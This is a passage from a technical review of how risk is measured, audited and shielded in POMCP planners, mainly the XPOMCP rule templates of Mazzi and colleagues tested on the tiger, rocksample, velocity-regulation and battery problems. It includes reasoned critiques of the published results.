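Neither action risk nor execution risk measures severity. Suppose one move has a 4% chance of a scrape that loses 10 points, and another has a 4% chance of an injury that loses 1,000. If the expert counts both outcomes as undesired, each move has an action risk of 4%.

Average reward accounts for the size of rewards, but it can make an unreliable plan look attractive. Chatterjee and colleagues compare a policy that earns 10,000 in one run out of 100 and nothing in the rest with a policy that earns 100 in 99 runs out of 100. The first has the higher average, 100 against 99, although it nearly always earns nothing.

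Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it reflects how severe the bad outcomes are. Take α = 5%. For the move that risks a scrape, four-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes are scrapes, each with a loss of 10, and the rest involve no damage, so the CVaR is (4 × 10 + 1 × 0)/5 = 8. For the move that risks an injury, it is 800.

CVaR adds less information when every bad outcome carries the same penalty, as in velocity regulation. Ignoring the reward for speed, CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is 40 for a 2% risk of a 100-point collision, 80 for a 4% risk, and 100 for any risk of 5% or more. It is therefore the same for the recorded fast move at 5.05% and the one at 12.9%, while their action risks clearly differ.

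CVaR is a coherent risk measure, a class that *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) applies to POMDPs. These measures turn an uncertain cost into a single number and satisfy four conditions. An option that never costs more than another cannot be riskier. Adding a known cost raises the measure by that amount. Multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the measure by the same number. The risk of a weighted average of two costs is no greater than the same weighted average of their risks. The paper shows that finding the best policy under such a measure is undecidable in general, so its method searches only among controllers with limited memory.

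Action risk assigns a number to how dangerous an action is, but it is not a risk measure in this technical sense. It fails the third condition because making a collision twice as severe does not change its probability. The battery rule contains a number for the danger of an action, because it compares a chance of success with a threshold. The published rule for fast driving contains only two probabilities about the segment, and the risk formula appears only in the requirement on its thresholds. An expert who cares about severity can partly account for it by setting separate limits for different undesired outcomes, such as 5% for a scrape and 0.01% for an injury.

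Several papers from 2026 build CVaR into planners that, like POMCP, choose each action as they go. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts three existing algorithms by replacing the ordinary average over what might happen next with CVaR at each simulated step. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary planning, and lower values make the agent more cautious. The change also affects exploration, so the paper uses error bounds for CVaR to derive a new bonus for rarely tried actions. In its benchmark tests, the adapted planners' bad outcomes were less severe than those of the originals.

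The paper is, to its authors' knowledge, the first to propose online planning in a risk-averse POMDP setting. That is right only if "risk-averse" means optimizing a measure like CVaR, since Chatterjee and colleagues had already built a version of POMCP that limits the probability of a poor result in 2018. Applying CVaR at every step also makes caution accumulate. At α = 0.5, a single step can double the weight of a bad outcome, so ten steps can multiply it by up to 1,024. A value of α that seems moderate for one decision may therefore be extremely cautious for a long plan.

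*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) is closer to action risk, because it applies CVaR to the cost of the immediate step. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses new bounds on CVaR to speed up policy evaluation. *POMDPPlanners* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) provides open-source software with safety-critical versions of standard test problems. None of these methods needs expert-written rules, but someone must assign a cost to every outcome, which brings back the difficulty of choosing penalties that templates were meant to avoid.

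### When the simulator is wrong

An action risk is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. The model gives the chance of a collision in each kind of segment, and the robot also uses the model's probabilities to update its belief from sensor reports.

An error in the collision table directly affects the risk estimate. Suppose the table gives a fast robot a 0.028 probability of colliding in a clear segment, but the true probability is 0.056. At the corner belief (0.910, 0.079, 0.011), the true risk is then 6.2%, while the formula still gives 3.7%.

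An error in the sensor model is harder to spot. Suppose that, in the model, the sensor reports obstacles in lightly obstructed segments 79% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. A robot that starts out treating the three difficulties as equally likely and receives three reports of no obstacles will be 94% sure that its segment is clear. The rule allows it to drive fast, with a calculated risk of 3.5%. With the correct sensor figure, it would be only 72% sure, and the risk would be 5.2%.

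Neither mistake would show up in a trace from the same simulator, because the simulated collisions would match the incorrect table. Mazzi and colleagues take their coefficients from the simulator they use to test the rules, so their results do not show how accurate the calculated risks would be for a real robot.

Coherent risk measures give some protection. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* cites earlier work showing that they can account for errors in a model. CVaR does this because it equals the expected cost under the most pessimistic model in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in the original. A planner with α = 0.5 in effect allows for collisions being twice as common as in its table, which would have covered both of the errors above.

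This protection doesn't cover outcomes to which the model gives zero probability, since twice zero is still zero. The collision table lists zero risk for slow driving in every segment, and action risk and CVaR both use that figure, although in a real warehouse somebody could walk into a slow robot. An engineer with records from the real robot can test the model by adding up the calculated risks of all the robot's moves and comparing the sum with the number of collisions. If the risks add up to 4 and the robot has collided 12 times, the table or the beliefs are wrong, and the rule's 5% limit does not keep the actual risk to 5%.

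## Auditing recorded decisions offline

A log of a planner's behaviour can reveal individual bad decisions as well as errors in the model. An engineer can look for these decisions by checking the log against a rule. This audit comes too late to prevent them, but it needs only the log and does not interfere with the running agent.

### From a template to a list of suspect decisions

Mazzi and colleagues describe the audit as a loop in which the expert writes a rule template, fits it to the trace, inspects the worst of the unexpected decisions, and revises the template or the planner.

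For each violation, the program reports the run, step, action and belief, so an engineer can go straight to that step in the log. In one example, the robot drove fast at step 4 of run 2, although it gave its segment only a 38% chance of being clear and a 31% chance of each kind of obstruction.

An expert might prefer to ask why the planner chose high speed over medium speed, which researchers in explainable planning call a contrastive question. Mazzi and colleagues avoid such questions because a planner like POMCP may not have the information needed to answer them. With a template, the expert instead asks a simpler question, whether the choice fits a pattern they expect.

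Since POMCP relies on random simulations, a flagged decision may be a rare accident or something the planner does every time. Running the planner 100 times from the same belief would show which. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing the failures of AI agents, similarly tests whether an error recurs. It first explains the failure by identifying the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where the error occurred, the condition that triggered it and a correction. It then builds a new test, checks that the test is valid, and runs the same agent on it.

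### When the template is wrong

An audit can reveal mistakes made by the expert rather than the planner. For example, the reversed template described earlier has the robot move fast only when its path is cluttered.

Suppose a robot sensibly drove fast on 300 of 3,500 steps, always when heavy obstruction was very unlikely. The solver must fit a threshold x to the rule "move fast exactly when p2 ≥ x", where p2 is the probability of heavy obstruction. A low x would allow the 300 fast moves, but it would also require fast driving on most of the other 3,200 steps, when the robot drove slowly. The best fit is therefore an x so high that the rule never allows fast driving and flags all 300 fast moves as violations.

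In Mazzi's example, the expert would then see a message that the robot moved fast although its confidence of being in a cluttered segment was 0%. His example for a correct template and a faulty planner is a robot that moved fast when this confidence was 85%. The two messages have the same form, so the expert can tell whether the template or the planner is at fault only by knowing that clutter is dangerous.

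An auditor also cannot tell from the number of violations whether the planner or the template is wrong. If a planner's simulator had the labels for clear and heavily obstructed segments swapped, the planner would drive fast in clutter, and nearly all its fast moves would violate a correct template. The expert and the planner can also both be right, as with the very short subsegment where driving fast gained almost nothing and the template did not account for length.

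### Planted faults in the tiger problem

Measuring how well an audit works requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Mazzi and colleagues knew this for the tiger problem because an exact algorithm, incremental pruning, gave them the optimal policy. They counted any decision that differed from it as an error.

The researchers deliberately caused errors by setting the exploration constant c too low. For each of the values 110 (the correct one), 85, 65 and 40, they recorded 50 traces of 1,000 runs, with at most ten steps per run. The planner made no errors at 110.

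The baseline detector was isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding anomalies. It splits the data at random values until each point is separated from the rest, and treats points that need few splits as anomalous. It received the same belief-action pairs as XPOMCP, but no template. The user has to set the "contamination", the share of the data to flag.

Mazzi and colleagues scored both detectors in several ways. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a detector flags 30 decisions, of which 18 are among the 20. Its precision is 18/30, or 60%, and its recall is 18/20, or 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

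F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72.

F1 describes a detector at one setting, while the other two scores cover a range of settings from strict to lenient. The area under the curve (AUC) is measured on a plot of recall against the share of correct decisions that the detector wrongly flags. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct decision, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Average precision is the area under a plot of precision against recall, and guessing gives a value close to the share of errors in the data.

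| c | Share of wrong decisions | Detector | AUC | Average precision | F1 at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | XPOMCP | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.979 |
| 85 | 0.04% | Isolation forest | 0.964 | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.0% | XPOMCP | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 65 | 2.0% | Isolation forest | 0.992 | 0.539 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.7% | XPOMCP | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.980 |
| 40 | 23.7% | Isolation forest | 0.675 | 0.333 | 0.437 |

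The papers label the column of error rates "% errors" but print fractions, so 0.2374 means about 24%. The single c = 40 trace discussed earlier confirms this. Of its 2,659 steps, 1,058 violated the fitted rule, and XPOMCP flagged 637 (24% of the total), which were exactly the steps with wrong decisions. Isolation forest had an F1 score of 0.59 on the same trace.

At c = 40, XPOMCP took about 13 seconds per trace, compared with 0.64 seconds for isolation forest, but the difference hardly matters for an offline audit.

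### Why isolation forest did badly

The three values of c caused different difficulties. When c was 65, in most errors the agent opened a door without listening first. These decisions were rare and differed from the rest, so isolation forest found nearly all of them, although it also flagged some correct ones.

At 40, errors were too common to look like anomalies. The best contamination setting was 0.5, the highest that Mazzi and colleagues tried, so the algorithm flagged half of all steps. Its F1 score and accuracy of 58.5% imply that only about a third of the flagged steps were errors, and that it missed about a third of all errors. XPOMCP did not have this problem, because the expert's requirement of more than 90% confidence stayed the same however often the planner broke it.

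The opposite problem arose at 85. Under the best policy, a trace of 1,000 runs has about 3,700 steps and only one or two errors. Even with an AUC of 0.964, about 130 correct decisions look more suspicious than a typical error, and an engineer would have to read them first. This is why the average precision is only 0.057.

The test was also somewhat unfair to isolation forest at this setting. Mazzi and colleagues tried 100 evenly spaced contamination values between 0 and 0.5, and the best was 0.01. With that value, the algorithm has to flag about 37 steps when only one or two are errors, so its precision cannot exceed about 4%. They did not try a value near the true error rate of 0.0004. Still, a real user would not know the error rate in advance, and XPOMCP does not need it.

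The larger imbalance is that only XPOMCP had an expert's help. Mazzi and colleagues say they wanted to measure the benefit of such knowledge, and the comparison shows that it is large. It is much weaker evidence for the value of fitting thresholds. In tiger, the agent's confidence is always clearly below or clearly above 90%, so the 90% requirement alone separates premature openings from justified ones. If all 637 errors in the single c = 40 trace were premature openings, as the published examples suggest, a program that flagged every door opened below 90% would have found the same 637 without a solver. A comparison with that simple check would have been more informative.

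Tiger also suits the method unusually well because its optimal policy has exactly the form of the template. In a larger problem, some of a good planner's decisions will not fit any short formula. An audit will therefore flag some good decisions, but the tiger results cannot show how many.

### Rocksample with too few simulations

In the other three problems, nobody knows which decisions were wrong, so the results are counts of flagged decisions without a measure of accuracy.

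Changing c has little effect in rocksample, because the POMCP program favors promising actions from the start. Mazzi and colleagues instead reduced the number of simulations, which is also the number of particles. They counted two kinds of disagreement with the fitted rule: sampling a rock when confidence was too low, and checking a rock when confidence was already high enough to sample it.

| Simulations per decision | Unsafe samples | Unnecessary checks |
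|---|---|---|
| 262,144 (2¹⁸) | 0 | 1 |
| 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 0 | 4 |
| 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 0 | 3 |
| 32,768 (2¹⁵) | 0 | 7 |
| 16,384 (2¹⁴) | 15 | 0 |
| 8,192 (2¹³) | 35 | 1 |
| 4,096 (2¹²) | 135 | 0 |
| 2,048 (2¹¹) | 237 | 1 |

One would expect this pattern from a planner that has too little time to find the risk in an action. Eleven rocks can be valuable or worthless in 2,048 combinations, so the weakest planner started with an average of one particle per combination. The results suggest that an audit can be used in practice to find how far someone can cut the number of simulations before unsafe decisions appear. Here the limit lies between 16,384 and 32,768 simulations.

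However, the counts depend on what the expert calls unsafe. All the fitted thresholds were below the break-even point, so the planner may have made bad samples even where the table shows zero.

### Velocity regulation and battery

For velocity regulation and battery, Mazzi and colleagues returned to lowering c, and recorded 100 runs for each setting:

| Problem | c | Flagged decisions | Failed runs |
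|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity regulation | 103 (correct) | 2 | 0 |
| Velocity regulation | 90 | 4 | 1 |
| Velocity regulation | 70 | 51 | 9 |
| Velocity regulation | 50 | 171 | 31 |
| Battery | 60 (correct) | 6 | 0 |
| Battery | 20 | 25 | 1 |
| Battery | 5 | 322 | 11 |

At c = 90, 33 of the 3,500 decisions were violations, and an engineer would need to read only the four flagged ones. The most extreme was the fast move made when the robot's belief was almost exactly one third for each difficulty. In a shorter trace that accompanies the 2021 paper, Mazzi and colleagues list a fast move with the same belief at the first step of a run, before the robot had received any report about obstacles.

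If every run starts from roughly this belief, the planner faced the same decision 100 times in the longer trace and appears to have chosen high speed only once. An engineer who watched a few runs would probably have missed the fault.

On a map that places similar beliefs close together, two of the four flagged moves were far from any group of other fast moves, but the other two were near one, and many isolated points were not flagged. So the audit was not simply flagging unusual beliefs. Whether it flagged the right ones is a matter of judgement, but the four moves had a collision chance of between 6.8% and 12.9%, which supports the choice.

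The rise in flagged decisions as c falls is probably an underestimate, because each planner is checked against a rule fitted to its own trace. The c = 50 rule allows a fast move at a 30% chance of a clear segment, but that move is 0.13 from the well-tuned planner's rule, far enough to be flagged. An engineer with a trusted rule from an earlier version should audit later versions against it instead of fitting a new one each time.

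The column of failed runs may not be independent evidence that flagged decisions are harmful. Even in clear segments, about 106 fast moves are enough to make a collision 95% likely, and moving at medium speed through obstructed segments adds further risk, so it is hard to believe that 3,500 decisions at c = 103 led to no collisions. Mazzi and colleagues write that the risky moves that violate the rule sometimes lead to a crash, so the column may include only crashes that followed such moves. If so, the two columns would rise together partly because of how crashes were counted.

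In the battery problem, flagged decisions are often wasteful rather than dangerous. At c = 5, 122 of the 322 decisions were flagged because the robot recharged two or more times at the same station, which reduces the reward but cannot strand the robot. An engineer worried about safety would want to set these aside before reading the other 200.

### Decisions that a trace does not contain

An audit examines only the beliefs the agent happened to reach. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, a trace of 3,500 decisions has about a 70% chance of not containing it. A longer trace is more likely to include such a rare fault, but it won't include situations that never arise in the simulator.

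The researchers also planted all the faults in these experiments. Real systems have other faults, such as a sensor that reports stale readings or a program that updates the belief incorrectly. These faults make the recorded belief wrong, so a reckless action can comply fully with the rule.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, found a rendering fault while auditing robot controllers that search over candidate actions. During planning, the simulator sometimes produced a 3 × 3 mosaic of tiles instead of a normal camera image, without raising an error. When they repaired the rendering and reran the same configuration, the image at the same step was normal. The corruption was frequent during planning but rare in the official benchmark, where the system acts without planning. Anyone who looked only at the chosen actions might have blamed the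 planner for a fault in its input.

### Statistical model checking

Another way to examine a planner is to state a property that whole runs should have, simulate many runs and count how often the property holds. This is called statistical model checking. Its result is a claim with a confidence level, such as "with 95% confidence, the robot collides in fewer than 1% of runs".

Stricter claims require many more runs. If a planner failed 1% of the time, 299 runs would include at least one failure with a probability of about 95%, so 299 runs without a failure support the claim above. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 runs without a failure. By the same reasoning, the well-tuned battery planner's 100 runs without a failure show only that it probably fails less than 3% of the time.

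Mazzi and colleagues discuss a 2019 method by Newaz, Chaudhuri and Kavraki that applies statistical model checking to POMCP to verify goals such as reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. Mazzi and colleagues point out that these goals refer to the true state, not the agent's belief, and that the method needs many particles to give reliable results.

A robot that drives fast without knowing anything about its segment will usually avoid a collision, and a check on states counts that run as a success. A rule on beliefs flags the decision whatever its outcome, so it can find recklessness in far fewer runs, and it identifies which decision the engineer should look at. Unlike such rules, which judge single actions, statistical model checking measures the risk of a whole run and does not depend on an expert having thought of the right template.

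Ordinary model checking tries to cover every possible behaviour of a model instead of a sample. This is difficult when the state is hidden. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a guide to the model checker Storm, explains that Storm's interface has no regular model-checking function for POMDPs. A user can instead convert the problem into one whose states are beliefs, then explore and verify part of it. Even a complete answer would usually give the best or worst result any policy could achieve, not what POMCP does with a particular c.

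*Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning* (2017) instead uses POMCP to do the checking. To test whether the probability of an event within a given number of steps stays below a limit, a modified version of POMCP searches for the policy that makes the event most likely. The test covers the whole supervised system, so it would not reveal an occasional error by the planner that runs the robot.

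### Testing agents without a known right answer

Most recent work on testing concerns policies learned by trial and error, usually stored in a neural network. As in an audit, testers have too many situations to try and often no correct answer to compare with.

Metamorphic testing compares a policy's behavior across related cases, so the tester does not need to know the correct answer for each one. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, applies an earlier method in which a policy has a bug if it solves one case but fails an easier one. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a smaller starting angle makes the task easier. The tool found more than 100 such bugs in one policy. The same idea would suit velocity regulation, where a robot that drives fast at 85% confidence should not slow down at 95% if nothing else has changed. This check needs no threshold, but the tester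 still has to know what makes a case easier. With POMCP, the tester would also have to repeat each case to allow for random variation.

*Learning from the Test* (2026) uses trained challenger agents to detect optimality bugs, where the tested agent does worse than it could. With the best of three training methods, the challengers found an average of about 2,518 such bugs in each of five environments. In some environments, another training method produced challengers that earned more reward but found fewer bugs. For problems like rocksample that are too large to solve exactly, a challenger could partly substitute for the optimal policy, but it would miss any bug it shares with the tested agent.

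The paper also counts distinct bugs by dividing the possible starting states into a grid and counting the cells that contain at least one bug. An audit of a planner would benefit from a similar count, because many flagged decisions can reflect only a few problems. In the tiger trace, the 637 flagged decisions fall into two groups by their distance from the rule, which correspond to opening a door on too little evidence and opening one on none.

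Both approaches still need people who know the task. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ensuring generated test cases are solvable requires expert knowledge. Its method keeps cases known to be solvable that many different policies fail, so testers can reuse them on later agents. Someone auditing POMCP could build a similar collection from flagged beliefs and test every new version of the planner on it.

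Rules can be used to generate tests as well as to judge past behaviour. *AgenTest* (2026) extracts business rules for language-model agents in jobs such as airline and retail customer service, then creates conversations designed to make the agents break them. It found 89 bugs in agents running on one language model and 121 in agents running on another, while three other testing tools together found 26 and 49. Most of the bugs it found were new, but it missed 20 of the 26 and 25 of the 49 that the other tools found. According to the paper, these bugs arise when several goals interact in a long task, and testing one rule at a time does not create such interactions.

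## Blocking actions while the planner runs

Mazzi and colleagues also use their rules as a shield, which keeps POMCP from taking reckless actions while the agent runs. An audit finds such actions only after the robot has taken them. The shield uses the same rule, distance and tolerance as an audit, but a mistake in any of them changes what the robot does.

### Removing options or replacing choices

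In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues distinguished two kinds of shield for agents that learn by trial and error. A preemptive shield removes disallowed actions before the agent chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose, then replaces the choice if it breaks a rule. In a 2019 method by Zhu and colleagues, for example, a simplified controller takes over when a neural network proposes an unsafe action.

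Mazzi and colleagues built a preemptive shield. (The abstract of their 2021 shielding paper describes a module that substitutes actions POMCP has already selected, but the procedure inside the paper removes them beforehand.)

When a planner searches, the timing of the shield affects how good the alternative action will be, because POMCP concentrates its simulations on whatever looks best. Suppose it runs 30,000 of its 32,768 simulations on driving fast. If a post-posed shield then rejects fast driving, the planner has only 2,768 simulations for comparing slow and medium speed. A preemptive shield rules out fast driving first, so the planner can use all 32,768 simulations on the other two speeds.

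### How the shield filters actions

Before each decision, the shield draws up a list of legal actions. It keeps an action if any one of these conditions holds:

- The shield has no rule for the action.
- The current belief satisfies the action's rule.
- The current belief does not satisfy the rule, but it is closer than the tolerance to at least one of the 1,000 random beliefs that represent the rule.

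If no action qualifies, the list contains only a "safe action" the designer picked in advance. POMCP then searches as usual, except that every simulation must start with an action from the list.

For example, the velocity regulation rule for c = 90 allows fast driving when the segment is clear with probability at least 0.910 or heavily obstructed with probability at most 0.011. If the robot's belief is (0.678, 0.228, 0.094) for clear, lightly obstructed and heavily obstructed, it meets neither condition. The nearest belief that would allow fast driving is 0.146 away, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.10, so the shield removes fast driving from the list of allowed actions. Slow and medium speed stay on the list because no rule restricts them.

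The planner still has to choose between the other two speeds. At this belief, medium speed has a 2.6% risk of collision, compared with 6.8% for fast speed. With that risk, medium speed has an expected reward of about 0.2 over a 1.4-metre subsegment, while slow speed has 1.4. A planner that considered only this move should therefore choose slow speed, but the shield would also allow medium speed.

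In the tiger problem, all three actions have rules, and the shield leaves the planner nothing to decide. With the thresholds fitted at c = 40 (listen up to 0.847, open from 0.966), the distances at the three levels of confidence that the agent reaches are:

| Confidence in the likelier door | Distance from the rule for listening | Distance from the rule for opening that door | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
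| 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 | Listen |
| 0.85 | 0.003 | 0.15 | Listen |
| 0.97 | 0.16 | 0 | Open |

Only the optimal action remains each time, so the exploration constant and the number of simulations no longer affect the agent's behaviour. The tolerance also corrects the listening threshold of 0.847, which would otherwise have prevented the agent from listening after one roar.

Mazzi and colleagues chose listening as the safe action for tiger. The agent never needs it with these thresholds, because the tolerance closes the gap between the two rules by making listening legal up to about 0.93 and opening legal from about 0.90. In the other three problems only one action has a rule, so the list of legal actions can never be empty. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well a default action works.

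Mazzi and colleagues assume that most problems have a suitable default action, such as waiting to gather more data. This assumption can fail, for example when a robot is nearly out of charge between two stations. The robot gains nothing by waiting, and moving may strand it.

### Why the shield filters only the first action

Each POMCP simulation treats one particle as the true state, so the robot's segment is either clear or obstructed, and there is no uncertainty for a rule about beliefs to check. Mazzi and colleagues therefore apply the shield only to the first action of each simulation, where the real belief is available.

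A program could estimate future beliefs from the particles that the search tree collects at later points, but these estimates soon become too coarse to compare with a threshold. In velocity regulation, three speeds and two possible reports give six branches per move. If the simulations spread evenly, 32,768 of them leave about 900 particles on a branch after two moves, 25 after four moves and 4 after five. Four particles are too few to distinguish a confidence of 0.85 from one of 0.91.

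As a result, the planner values its first action as if the shield would not restrict its later ones. In rocksample, for example, a planner with too few simulations might send the robot five cells to a doubtful rock to sample it. When the robot arrives, the shield forbids the sample, and the robot has lost 5 points on a plan it could not finish.

Ideally, the robot would then check the rock and sample it if the result was good. Mazzi found that the shielded planner often did not. The shield blocked unsafe samples but did not make the planner better at finding good actions, so it ignored some rocks that might have been valuable. Planners that ran more simulations made extra checks in the same situations.

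Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, liken the XPOMCP shield to their own "prior pruning", which also filters only the first action. They point out that the planner may then base its estimates on unsafe simulations. Their alternative checks every simulated action and cuts off a branch of the tree if its particles include a state from which safety is no longer certain. This method generally earned higher returns than prior pruning.

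The comparison suggests that filtering only the first action has a drawback, but shielding later actions too would be hard to transfer to XPOMCP. Sheng and colleagues require the probability of reaching an unsafe state to be zero, so a single particle that reaches one is enough to reject an action, whereas checking a rule with a threshold of 0.91 takes many particles. Mazzi and colleagues left shielding later actions to future work in 2021, and their 2023 version still filters only the first action.

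### The battery shield

The battery rule states exactly when the robot should recharge, but the printed procedure uses only the "only when" half. It can therefore remove recharging when the battery is full enough, but it cannot require recharging when the charge is too low. Driving on and checking the gauge also remain legal at low charge because neither has a rule, so POMCP can still select a drive that strands the robot.

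Yet Mazzi and colleagues write that the shield forces the robot to recharge when its chance of success is too low. They do not explain how. Mazzi's thesis contains the same procedure but no battery problem, so it does not explain this either.

The results suggest that the program did more than the printed procedure. At c = 5, the shield intervened 155 times in 100 runs. If each intervention had only cancelled a needless recharge, saving 5 points, the average return would have risen by about 8 points. It rose by 12, so the shield probably also prevented some breakdowns.

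A rule for driving would produce the intended behaviour without changing the procedure. The robot could leave a station only when its chance of reaching the next one was at or above the fitted threshold. Below that, the shield would remove driving, and the robot could only recharge or check the gauge. Mazzi and colleagues decided against a rule for driving because they expected the recharging rule to prevent dangerous situations. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* describes a shield for POMCP that does restrict the dangerous action, barring anything that might eventually exhaust the agent's supply. This shield derives its limits from a model rather than an expert's rule.

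### Results in the four problems

To test the shields, Mazzi and colleagues first recorded a trace with the unshielded planner, usually with a setting they had deliberately made wrong. They fitted a rule to that trace, then ran the same planner again with the shield. Tiger had 1,000 runs per setting and the other problems 100. The settings below are values of c, except in rocksample, where they are numbers of simulations:

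| Problem | Setting | Return without shield | Return with shield | Interventions | Reported as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 | No |
| Tiger | 85 | 3.60 | 3.70 | 4 | Yes |
| Tiger | 60 | 3.27 | 3.70 | 113 | Yes |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 | Yes |
| Rocksample | 16,384 | 13.01 | 13.14 | 15 | No |
| Rocksample | 8,192 | 12.32 | 12.39 | 35 | No |
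| Rocksample | 4,096 | 10.21 | 11.98 | 135 | Yes |
| Rocksample | 2,048 | 8.83 | 10.25 | 237 | Yes |
| Velocity regulation | 103 (correct) | 24.72 | 26.05 | 7 | Yes |
| Velocity regulation | 90 | 18.03 | 22.68 | 12 | Yes |
| Velocity regulation | 70 | 4.94 | 8.97 | 51 | Yes |
| Velocity regulation | 50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 171 | No |
| Battery | 60 (correct) | 46.79 | 48.82 | 6 | Not stated |
| Battery | 20 | 34.49 | 43.04 | 22 | Not stated |
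| Battery | 5 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 155 | Not stated |

The average return never fell. In tiger, the shield restored the optimal return at every setting, as expected when it leaves only one legal action. The other problems show more about how a shield and a planner work together, because the planner still makes most of the decisions in them.

At c = 50 in velocity regulation, the shield intervened 171 times but added less than one point of return per run. Mazzi and colleagues report this as a 137% increase, but the percentage is large only because the original return was close to zero. They explain that the faulty planner also made many mistakes at slow and medium speed, such as driving slowly on a clear path, and the shield had no rule for those. The same planner with the correct c and no shield had a return of 24.72.

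Mazzi and colleagues don't mention a significance test for battery, but the gains look too large for chance. At c = 5, the average rises from 30.29 ± 1.88 to 42.52 ± 0.36. They call the number after each ± a standard deviation, but it is probably a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. In tiger, a run ends near +7 or near −100, so returns should have a standard deviation of about 19. Dividing that by the square root of 1,000 gives 0.60, close to the printed 0.62.

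Some of the smaller gains are less certain than they appear in the table. At c = 85 in tiger, a rise of 0.098 per run totals 98 points over 1,000 runs, about the penalty for one encounter with the tiger. A difference of one encounter in 1,000 runs could easily be due to chance, although Mazzi and colleagues report it as significant. At c = 103 in velocity regulation, the total gain of 133 points could come from avoiding one to a few collisions, depending on how late in the run they would have occurred.

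### What the intervention counts mean

A preemptive shield makes interventions hard to count. Once the shield has removed fast driving from the planner's options, the planner's output can't show whether it would have chosen to drive fast. Finding out would require a second, unshielded search from the same belief. Mazzi and colleagues do not describe how they counted interventions.

At least some of these counts appear to come from the earlier audit. All four rocksample counts (15, 35, 135 and 237) and the velocity regulation counts of 51 and 171 are identical to the numbers of unsafe samples that the audit found in the unshielded traces. A shielded run takes a different course after its first blocked action, so six exact matches are very unlikely unless both sets of counts describe the same recorded runs. In those six cases, the column probably gives the number of recorded decisions that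 the shield would have blocked.

### Which rules produced these returns

The 2023 paper presents the results as tests of "risk-aware" shields, whose rules include a hard limit on risk, set at a 5% collision risk for velocity regulation. But the returns, running times and interventions for this problem are the same as in the 2021 paper, which used the template with the third condition and a floor of 0.9 instead of a limit on risk. The published figures therefore come from a shield without the 5% limit.

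The rocksample returns and times in the 2023 paper also probably come from looser shields than the ones it describes. They match those in Mazzi's thesis to two decimals, but the thesis did not require a confidence of at least 0.8 for sampling. For 4,096 and 2,048 simulations, the fitted thresholds were 0.620 and 0.627 in the thesis, and 0.800 and 0.801 in the paper. Shields that different are unlikely to produce identical average returns. The intervention counts in the thesis (5, 7, 52 and 65) differ from those in the paper.

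This matters because the hard limit on risk is the 2023 paper's main addition to the shield. The battery template has no hard limit. Tiger is the only case where the returns clearly come from a shield with such a limit, and the 2021 paper had already used the same one.

The rocksample returns also cast doubt on the penalty of 100 that the 2023 paper gives for sampling a worthless rock. In the thesis, the planner with 2,048 simulations made 70 samples at confidences below 0.627. With that penalty, each sample would lose at least 31 points on average, and together they would lose about 22 points per run before discounting. Even if they all came as late as step 30, the discounted loss would be nearly 5 points per run, but the shield raised the return by only 1.4.

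A penalty of 10 fits these figures much better, and Mazzi gives that value in a later chapter of the thesis. If 10 is correct, the break-even confidence for sampling is 0.5 instead of about 0.91. The floor of 0.8 would then be well above break-even, and the objection that it permits sampling at an average loss would no longer apply.

### Running time

The shield computes its list once per decision, because the belief does not change during the search. Checking a belief against a rule takes a fixed amount of work, while the time needed to measure distances grows in proportion to the number of representative beliefs.

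The shield barely changed the average execution time in tiger and velocity regulation. A velocity regulation run took about 10 seconds with or without it. Battery runs became faster at the faulty settings, going from 1.55 to 1.13 seconds at c = 20. Rocksample runs became 8% to 20% slower, and the largest increase was from 14.3 to 17.1 seconds at 16,384 simulations. Generating a shield, which has to be done only once, took from 3 seconds for battery to about 50 for velocity regulation.

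A shield can also save time by letting the planner reach a similar return with fewer simulations. In rocksample, the shielded planner averaged a return of 10.25 with 2,048 simulations and took 2.4 seconds. The unshielded planner needed 4,096 simulations and 4.1 seconds to average 10.21.

### What the shield guarantees

The procedure ensures that POMCP takes an action that has a rule only if the current belief satisfies the rule or lies within the tolerance. The safe action is an exception, because the agent may take it even when its own rule has rejected it. Errors in the sampled distances do not weaken the guarantee, because overestimated distances can only make the shield stricter.

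The shield does not restrict actions without a rule, so it still permits medium speed at beliefs where that speed's collision risk is above 5%. The guarantee covers only single steps, and it depends on the agent's belief, which a faulty sensor model can distort.

Mazzi acknowledges that some problems allow no formal guarantee of safety, because an agent may hold the same belief in two situations, one safe and one that can lead to a forbidden state. He argues that a designer should then aim for a risk-aware system rather than a risk-free one. This is reasonable for velocity regulation, where a robot that accepted no risk would have to drive slowly all the time.

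### Tests under other conditions

The main experiments tested each shield with the same faulty settings that had produced its trace. This was demanding in one respect, because the solver had to extract a useful rule from flawed behaviour, but it does not show whether the shield would still work after an engineer changed the planner or the map. Reusing the same scenarios is a smaller concern, because a rule with a few thresholds can hardly overfit to thousands of decisions.

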